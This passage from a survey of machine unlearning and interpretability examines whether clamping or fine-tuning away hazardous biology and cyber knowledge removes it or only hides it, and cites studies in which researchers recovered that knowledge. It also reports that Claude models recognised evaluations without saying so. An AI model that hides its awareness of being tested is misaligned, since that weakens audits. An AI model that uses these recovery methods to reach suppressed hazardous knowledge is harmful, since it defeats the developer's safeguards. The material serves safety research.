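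*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), 15 of the 18 facts tested each took between 44 and 273 neurons to erase. If facts are spread across SAE features in a similar way, we shouldn't expect setting one feature to zero to have much effect.

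The other explanation is that the encoder only detects that the text is about biology, and clamping the feature to a negative value then adds a vector so large that later layers can't process the activation properly. The model would then fail at whatever it was doing.

Farrell and colleagues tested this by clamping a random feature, instead of the chosen biology feature, to a large negative value whenever the biology feature was active. In the newer model, this was much less effective at unlearning and harmed the prediction of web text more, so the direction of the push mattered. In the older model, random features worked just as well as the biology features. The second explanation therefore fits the older model, where they also showed that zero ablation had no effect.

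A model's confidence in a wrong answer doesn't show whether knowledge was suppressed or removed, because a model can be confidently wrong even after losing a fact. According to 凤凰网, when Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that help a model recall that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead.

The two explanations differ about where the knowledge is during the clamp. If the feature wasn't necessary, the information is still in the activation and the clamp outweighs it. If the clamp disrupts the model, the knowledge may be intact but unusable while the disruption lasts. Testing the clamp on harmless biology questions could help distinguish the two. Disruption should spoil every answer on which the features are active. If the clamp only outweighs the information, it should spoil mainly the answers that depend on the feature's direction.

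Neither explanation implies that the knowledge was removed. The clamp changes activations but not weights, and Farrell and colleagues state that the weights still contain the knowledge. The reordering test also points to suppression. The clamp made the model wrong on the chosen question in 19 of 24 orders, but for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. A model that gives the wrong answer in only 2 orders hasn't lost the knowledge. Cui and colleagues later restored 90 of 91 quiz answers while a similar clamp was still on.

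### Clamping only when the prompt is about the topic

A biology feature can be active on a token even if the prompt as a whole has nothing to do with hazardous biology. Muhamed and colleagues blamed this for the side effects of Farrell and colleagues' clamp and added a gate. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute each feature's average squared value on hazardous text and on ordinary text, and choose features for which the first is much larger than the second.
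2. For each prompt, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active.
3. Compare this share with a threshold, set so that about 95% of ordinary texts fall below it.
4. If the share is above the threshold, clamp all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 10%. If the features are active on one token of a 20-token prompt, the share is 5% and the model runs normally. If they are active on eight tokens, the share is 40% and the clamp applies to all 20 tokens.

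The researchers tested the method on the newer of Farrell and colleagues' two models, using the 522 questions that model had answered correctly in every order. For each method, the table gives the setting that lowered quiz accuracy most while keeping accuracy on unrelated questions at about 99% or more. MT-Bench again grades written answers out of 10.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated MMLU questions | MT-Bench |
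|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Gated clamping | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

Gated clamping lowered the quiz score to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, and the model got about two more of the 305 unrelated questions wrong. Requiring 99% accuracy on unrelated questions puts methods without a gate at a disadvantage, because they can lower the quiz score further only by causing more side effects. The unrelated questions again left out biology. As with the gates for refusal steering, the method is more specific because the gate detects the topic, not because the clamping itself has a more specific effect on the model.

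The theory behind the first step is less secure than the results. Muhamed and colleagues prove that a feature's average squared value is proportional to the effect of setting it to zero, if the feature pushes the output in the same direction in every context. Hoang and colleagues found that very few of the features they studied do this. The theorem also concerns setting features to zero, which Farrell and colleagues found ineffective, whereas the method sets them to negative values. Squared values may still be a good practical guide to which features to clamp.

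Muhamed and colleagues report that knowledge suppressed by their method is harder to restore through retraining than knowledge targeted by gradient-based unlearning methods. Since their method starts from unchanged weights, this resistance can't come from removing the knowledge, so the clamp must still be suppressing it after retraining.

### Writing the suppression into the weights

A clamp protects a model only while it is applied. This is a problem for developers who publish their model's weights, because other people can run the model without the clamp. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fine-tuning the model to suppress the features by itself.

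Their method, CRISP, first counts the tokens on which each feature is active in hazardous and in harmless text from the same field. From the features with the largest difference, it keeps those whose total activity is also much higher on the hazardous text. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA to reduce a weighted sum of three losses. The first penalises activity of the chosen features on hazardous text. The second penalises departures from the original model's activations on harmless text. The third does the same for a few sentences on related topics, so that the model can still write fluently about the field. After training, the model runs without an SAE.

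The researchers tested CRISP on Llama-3.1-8B and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They tried 200 settings for each method, used half of the WMDP questions to choose among them, and reported results on the other half. Unlike the earlier studies, this one tested knowledge of ordinary biology, using high-school and college questions from MMLU. Fluency is graded from 0 to 2, as in AxBench.

| | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | All of MMLU | Fluency |
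|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions nearly to the level of guessing. It lowered accuracy on ordinary biology by less than 3 points, while RMU lowered it by 6 to 9. Both methods made the models' writing on biology less fluent, though CRISP had a smaller effect.

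The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret because the original models had less knowledge to remove. Gemma scored 33.9% before unlearning, and guessing would score about 25%, so any method could lower the score by at most about 9 points. CRISP lowered it to 27.3%. On the researchers' combined score for unlearning and side effects, the original Gemma model did better than any of the unlearned versions.

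Ashuach and colleagues call their method persistent, meaning that the change stays in the weights, not that the knowledge is gone. The first loss measures only the values of the chosen features, so training could lower it by moving the information into directions those features don't detect. The main experiments don't test for this. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist elsewhere in the model, and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

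The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* gives a general reason to expect suppressed knowledge to persist. Training spreads a capability across the weights in whatever way helps prediction, so a method that changes the weights only a little leaves most of what produces the capability intact. A small change could still delete a fact that depended on very few weights, but most of the facts that Shone and Dunlap tested depended on dozens or hundreds of neurons.

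### Restoring forgotten classes in image classifiers

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to test for hidden knowledge after unlearning in image classifiers, not language models. The researchers took a network pretrained on a very large collection of pictures, taught it ten classes, and then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one of them, such as birds.

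The researchers used an SAE to find 20 to 40 features specific to the forgotten class. They moved these features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model, and beyond, and checked whether the model recognised the class again. On both image datasets, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% for eight of the 12 methods, at one or more of the three layers tested. One of the eight was retraining the network on every class except the forgotten one. The researchers attribute that result to features the network had learned from the images it was first trained on, which retraining didn't erase.

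They conclude that most of the methods suppress a class without deleting it. The test is less decisive than this conclusion suggests, because the restored values come from the original model. The test multiplies the difference between a feature's values in the two models by ten and adds the result to the value in the unlearned model, so it increases a deleted feature more than a weakened one. If a feature has the value 4 in the original model and 3 in the unlearned one, the test sets it to 3 + 10 × 1 = 13. If unlearning has deleted the feature, so that its value is 0, the test sets it to 0 + 10 × 4 = 40.

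The test shows that later layers still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned network still detects birds in pictures. The one method that showed no restoration resets some of the network's layers, and those layers may have stopped responding to the old features. Jang and colleagues don't report a control that applies the same push to pictures of other things. If the network then answered "bird" for pictures of trucks, the answer would be coming from the push rather than the picture.

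### What a silent output can hide

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows how much such controls matter, using networks small enough to trace every feature. Each network compresses 16 known features into four numbers and rebuilds them. In the main experiments, features A and B share one direction with opposite signs. The researchers trained each network to keep its output for B near zero, then tested whether B was still in the network.

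The score was how often the output for B was higher on a random input that contained B than on one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. After suppression, the average over 100 networks was 0.505, so the output looked useless. Restoring a single number in the output layer to its earlier value raised the average to 0.815. A different edit also made the output larger, but lowered the average to 0.159 because the output now responded more to inputs without B. A tester who checked only inputs containing B would have mistaken the larger output for recovery.

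In that experiment, the researchers had frozen the part of the network that encodes the features, which guaranteed that B would survive there. When they let the encoding change too, restoring the same number no longer helped. A linear probe's score at detecting B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but a more flexible, nonlinear probe's score fell only from 0.931 to 0.722. Adding a little noise to the four numbers reduced the nonlinear probe's score to 0.502. The network had kept a faint trace of B that most methods of reading it would miss. A linear probe's failure to detect B is therefore weak evidence that B was deleted, as is B's absence from the output. Theorems on linear erasure have the same limitation.

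One result is more encouraging for removal. Training the network only to rebuild the other 15 features shrank the length of B's contribution to the four numbers from 0.2 to 0.0025, even though nothing in the training penalised the output for B. B had been interfering with the other features, so weakening it helped the network rebuild them. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way.

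### Hidden answers in unlearned language models

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It examines language models that other researchers had trained to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP and then published. It concludes that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

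According to 凤凰网, researchers tested 23 unlearned models in two ways. The first was the usual quiz, in which the model chooses a letter. Some models scored close to 25% on it. The second test compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. On this test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

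Shone and Dunlap also compared individual neurons before and after unlearning, and found two ways it can hide knowledge. Some methods had trained the model to disrupt its own processing when it reads text about cybersecurity, much as a backdoor changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger. These methods looked the most successful on the usual quiz. With other methods, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be suppressed near the output. Changing the internals brought suppressed answers back in some of the models.

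The count of 14 models may rest partly on questions that the original model answered without knowing the subject. If the cybersecurity questions contain cues like those that Farrell and colleagues found in the biology questions, a model could rank the right answer first both before and after the knowledge was really removed. This objection applies less to the evidence from inside the models. The other nine models didn't show the pattern on most questions, but this doesn't prove that they had lost the knowledge. Since all 23 models had changed weights, the results show that changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed.

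### When suppression may be enough

For some purposes, a developer may not need to remove knowledge from a model. Farrell and colleagues point out that clamping could still prevent harmful outputs when people can use the model only through an API, which takes in text and returns the model's answer. Suppression is enough for these users if no prompt they can write brings the knowledge out, because they can't turn off the clamp or inspect the activations.

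Suppression also has practical advantages over removal. A developer can undo a clamp that causes problems, or lift it for approved users such as vaccine researchers. Removal is harder to confine to one topic, because the same parts of a model serve unrelated knowledge. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron's contribution to one answer could damage the other.

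The argument holds only if the developer keeps the weights secure and controls who may retrain the model. It doesn't cover models with public weights, for which Ashuach and colleagues consider clamping ineffective.

Suppression may not hold up against different prompts. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a controlled Microsoft Research study of models that seemed, on standard tests, to have forgotten specific information. The researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts, and recovered the supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That is the highest figure and not a typical one, but it suggests that passing a standard test is not enough reason to rely on suppression.

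## What a guarantee would have to cover

A developer who offers a guarantee has to specify the behaviour, the class of changes the safeguard must withstand, and the failure rate they will allow. Otherwise, the claim that a clamp stops a model from helping with biological weapons could mean only that the model failed a quiz, or that nobody with a copy of its weights could ever get such help from it. A complete guarantee might be that the model gives usable weapons advice (the behaviour) in at most one in 10,000 (the failure rate) of the conversations that ordinary users start (the class of changes).

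### Five classes of changes

| Class of changes | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of test prompts | The results on those prompts |
| Ordinary use | A random sample of real conversations, large enough for the allowed failure rate |
| Adversarial prompts | Long, well-funded attacks by people and programs that know about the safeguard |
| Later fine-tuning | Retraining attempts with stated data, methods and budget |
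| Arbitrary internal changes | A proof, or recovery tests within a stated limit |

If n independent conversations, randomly sampled from ordinary use, contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Testing 300 conversations without a failure therefore only supports a limit of about 1%, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

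Sampling is no longer adequate evidence once someone chooses prompts to cause a failure. Even an attacker who guesses at random, with a 1% chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The evidence then has to come from a search at least as strong as the attacker's. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers, which are separate from the model's features. O'Brien and colleagues' test of their refusal clamp falls short of this standard because they optimised the attack strings against the unsteered model.

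A claim about fine-tuning needs a limit on the amount of retraining, since enough of it could teach any model the knowledge from scratch. A claim about changes to the model's internal activations needs a limit on the size of the change, where it is made or how it is chosen. No method can withstand such changes without a limit, because someone who can write any activation into the last layer can make the model produce any word, whether or not it ever knew the answer.

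The order reflects strength only roughly. A prompt reaches the later layers through the activations, so a clamp that withstood every change to the activations at its layer would also withstand every prompt. It might still fail after fine-tuning, which can alter how the later layers use those activations.

A method can fail against internal changes and still be useful in the two weakest classes. Suppose students using a biology tutor stray into hazardous topics 200 times a month, and a gated clamp blocks 170 of the answers. The clamp has still protected against those 170, even if a researcher with access to the activations could restore them all, as Cui and colleagues did for nearly all of their quiz answers.

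### What the theorem on linear erasure proves

Mathematical proofs exist for one narrow version of the problem, erasing a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives a formula for an edit that provably does this.

Let Y be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it, and let h' be the edited activation. A linear reader computes a weighted sum a·h' + b. The edit has succeeded if no such reader has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Convex losses include the ones that researchers normally use to train linear classifiers. The theorem says that this is true exactly when

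E[h' | Y = 1] = E[h' | Y = 0]

so the average edited activation must be the same with and without the concept. One half of the proof is short. If the two averages are equal, any weighted sum also has the same average in both groups. With a convex loss, variation around that average can only add to the expected loss, so the reader does no better than if it always gave the average.

When Y has two values, the edit can take the form

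h' = h − δ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Like an SAE feature, the edit measures activations along one direction, w, and changes them along another, δ. It changes the activations less, in average squared distance, than any other linear edit with an offset that makes the two averages equal.

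A two-dimensional example shows what the edit leaves behind. Suppose four activations are equally common: (0, 1) and (0, −1) when the concept is absent, and (2, 3) and (2, −3) when it is present. The group averages are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so their difference, δ, is (2, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the edit sets the first to its overall average, 1, and leaves the second unchanged.

| | Before the edit | After the edit | Average after the edit |
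|---|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| With the concept | (2, 3), (2, −3) | (1, 3), (1, −3) | (1, 0) |

A linear classifier trained on the edited points with the usual logistic loss gives each of them a 50% probability of having the concept. But two neurons are enough to recover the concept, because ReLU(h₂) + ReLU(−h₂) equals 1 on every point without it and 3 on every point with it. A language model's layers contain many such neurons, so the theorem does not rule out the rest of the model using the concept.

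Even a linear rule can beat chance here, since "answer yes if h₂ is above 2" is right on three of the four points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. But it is easy to read "no linear classifier can detect the concept" as a stronger claim than it is.

Belrose and colleagues also apply the edit at every layer, which removes any linear trace that neurons have rebuilt since the previous edit. But the neurons in each layer still compute nonlinear functions of the edited activation.

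### What linear erasure costs

The theorem also leaves gaps for linear readers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers estimate the averages from a sample, so the guarantee holds exactly on that sample but may not hold on new data. The paper also proves that erasing a concept overall can conflict with erasing it within a topic.

Their proof can be adapted to hazardous text. Suppose a fraction p₁ of hazardous texts and p₀ of harmless ones are about biology, and suppose an edit hides the hazard from linear readers within each topic. Then all biology texts have the same average activation, m_B, whether or not they are hazardous, and all other texts have the average m_N. The averages of hazardous and harmless texts as a whole differ by

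(p₁ − p₀)(m_B − m_N)

Hiding the hazard across all texts requires this to be zero. If hazardous texts are more often about biology, that means m_B = m_N, so a linear reader can no longer distinguish biology from other topics. If a developer keeps a linear signal for biology, the hazard therefore remains linearly detectable, either across all texts or within a topic.

Haijun He and colleagues tested this on image models. In hospital X-rays, a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a standard attack on the edited data was worse at detecting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure would have looked successful. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

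Erasing one concept can also damage a neighbouring one. In the toy networks of Samanta and colleagues, where features A and B share one direction with opposite signs, LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the network's error on A. If two directions have cosine similarity ρ, a linear edit that deletes one and leaves the other untouched must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 7 when ρ is 0.99. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can delete one without changing the other.

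EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* presents a version of LEACE that uses each text's true label to change the activation less. It warns that, because the edit depends on the label, it can increase the information about the concept that a nonlinear classifier can extract.

### When selected features are enough for a safe decision

A different proof concerns a controller that reads features to decide what the model should do. Li and Shen found that two on-off features left out information a controller needed. They also worked out exactly when selected features give the controller enough information.

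The controller picks from a fixed list of strategies, each with a loss between 0 and 1 in each situation. The selected features are decision-sufficient if the best rule that uses only them has the same average loss as the best rule that uses all the available information. If they are, any remaining shortfall in an actual controller comes from restrictions on its rules or from imperfect training, which a developer can fix without changing the features.

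When there are finitely many situations, the developer can group those that give the controller identical inputs. The features are decision-sufficient exactly when each group has a strategy that is best for every situation in it. Checking the situations only in pairs can miss a conflict, as this table of losses shows.

| Situation | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
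| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of these situations share a strategy with no loss, but no single strategy avoids loss in all three. A controller that can't tell them apart minimizes its worst expected loss by choosing a strategy at random, which gives an expected loss of ⅓ in each situation. Li and Shen prove that with m strategies, any conflict appears in some group of at most m situations, so with three strategies, checking groups of up to three is enough. They produced such a conflict in a controlled example, but the one they found in natural language did not replicate.

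The result assumes that the list of strategies is fixed, that a strategy works equally well however the controller came to choose it, that the losses are correct, and that the mix of situations stays the same. An attacker breaks the last assumption by sending the situations that the controller handles worst. The average loss can hide such situations, because one that makes up a thousandth of cases adds at most 0.001 to it, even if the controller always gets that situation completely wrong. Decision sufficiency is also relative to the available strategies, so if all of them are dangerous in a particular situation, the outcome can be bad even when the features are sufficient.

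### The assumptions behind claims about features

Li and Shen can compare the features with a full record of each situation. A developer who clamps SAE features has no such record and has to assume that the dictionary contains what matters inside the model. Lin and Liu list this as one of four assumptions behind causal claims about SAE features.

| Assumption | A possible check | Evidence so far |
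|---|---|---|
| The SAE finds the model's own features, not one of many possible sets | Train several SAEs and compare them | About a third of a larger SAE's features were missing from a smaller one |
| Features do not break down into simpler ones | Try to rebuild them from other features | Features of a larger SAE broke down into combinations of a smaller one's |
| Each feature stands for one concept | Use its label to predict its activity on new texts | Mixed |
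| The features capture everything causally relevant | Clamp them and run recovery tests | Cui and colleagues restored the behaviour in most cases |

The evidence in the first two rows comes from experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), which Lin and Liu cite. Successful steering doesn't test either of these assumptions. Lin and Liu explain that it shows a feature is causally relevant, but that a feature from an arbitrary set, or one made up of several simpler features, could steer the model just as well.

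All four checks can refute an assumption more easily than they can confirm it. This is most serious for completeness, which a guarantee depends on most, because clamping 20 perfectly labelled features gives no protection if the model can produce the behaviour through a twenty-first. When a recovery test fails to restore the behaviour, it shows only that one search, over one class of changes, found no way to do so.

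### Ways to close the gap

The simplest way to monitor the reconstruction error, as Cui and colleagues suggest, would be to raise an alarm when it is unusually long. But the error is never zero, so a small change to it can go undetected. If the error normally has a length of 10 and someone adds a perpendicular change of length 3, the new length is √109, or about 10.4. Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in the error's squared length from the activation, so a monitor could compare the error's length with its expected length and use a tighter threshold. It would still miss a change that alters the error's direction without lengthening it, and any change that passes through unclamped features.

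A developer could also drop the error and pass on only the reconstruction. This prevents the concept from passing through that layer outside the dictionary's features, but it also reduces performance, slightly in Phi-3 Mini and much more in some other models and layers. The concept could still affect the output through unclamped features, including any that have absorbed part of it, and through anything that later layers add.

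Constraints at several layers would deal with some of those later additions, but they would still leave many directions in which to look for a way around them. Suppose a developer clamps 20 features at each of 26 layers, making 520 constraints per token, in a model whose activations have 2,304 coordinates. A small change at the first layer affects each later feature approximately linearly, so at least 1,784 directions of change leave all 520 readings roughly as they were. Some of these directions may not affect behaviour, and finding a useful one may be harder than at a single layer. Each extra clamp also adds side effects, and Ma and colleagues found that the effects of steering at many layers were hard to predict from separate tests.

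Developers could instead train the model to resist recovery, by searching for changes that restore the behaviour and then training against them. Any resulting guarantee would cover only the kinds of change they searched for. In Samanta and colleagues' deeper toy networks, restoring a single number in the output layer barely helped the network detect the suppressed feature, with a score of 0.54 where guessing gives 0.5. Restoring that output's weights as well raised the score to 0.69, compared with 0.79 before suppression. A developer who had trained and tested only against the one-number change could have declared the feature unrecoverable.

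### Neurons instead of a dictionary

Neurons leave no reconstruction error because they are part of the model. Each neuron adds its value times a fixed vector to the running sum, and these contributions, plus any fixed offset, add up to exactly the neuron layer's output. The objection to using neurons has been that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, but several groups now dispute how much this matters.

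*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, and a language model given a short description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The non-activating passages were random text, which made the task easier than telling apart closely related passages.

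In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons that first puzzled researchers. Neurons in modern models can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these positive and negative sides in one Qwen model have one main function, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how weak activations are counted. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

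*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an early image classifier, where directions computed from the activations as a whole described the network more completely than neurons did and were easier to interpret. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in another early image network to its architecture, and found them much easier to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design. AlexNet may therefore be a poor guide to current language models, though an analogy can't settle that.

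Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for steering by what activates them and what they add to the output, with no further training. These neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Clamping neurons instead of sparse features would make it easier to list what the clamp leaves free, but the list would still be long. Attention heads also add to the running sum. A developer might have to find and clamp dozens or hundreds of neurons to control a single fact. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed barely affect the average prediction, but a rare behaviour could depend on them. In the same study, AI agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A developer therefore can't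 reliably use data from ordinary use to limit what an adversarial prompt might do inside a model, whichever units they clamp.

### Finding problems and preventing them

Some safety work only requires steering to have a causal effect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so weakening that recognition can make the test more informative, even if some of it remains. If the steered model behaves badly, the auditors can investigate, using other methods to check whether the steering itself caused the behaviour.

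Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used an interpretability tool in a similar way, but to read activations rather than steer them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

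In an audit, a false lead wastes time, and a missed problem leaves the auditors where they would have been without the tool. Missing a problem is more serious if the developer treats a clean audit as proof that the model is safe, or if the tool is the only safeguard and nothing else will catch the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding.

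The laboratories' interpretability teams have moved towards uses that do not require a complete understanding of the model. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic from fully understanding a model's mechanisms to work that should help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

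A monitor or clamp used alongside other safeguards can still lower the overall failure rate, but how much depends on how often they fail on the same requests. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and a clamp fails on 20%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 2%. If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the clamp, they miss 10%, the same as the classifier alone. An attacker will look for requests that get past both, so a developer has to test the two together.
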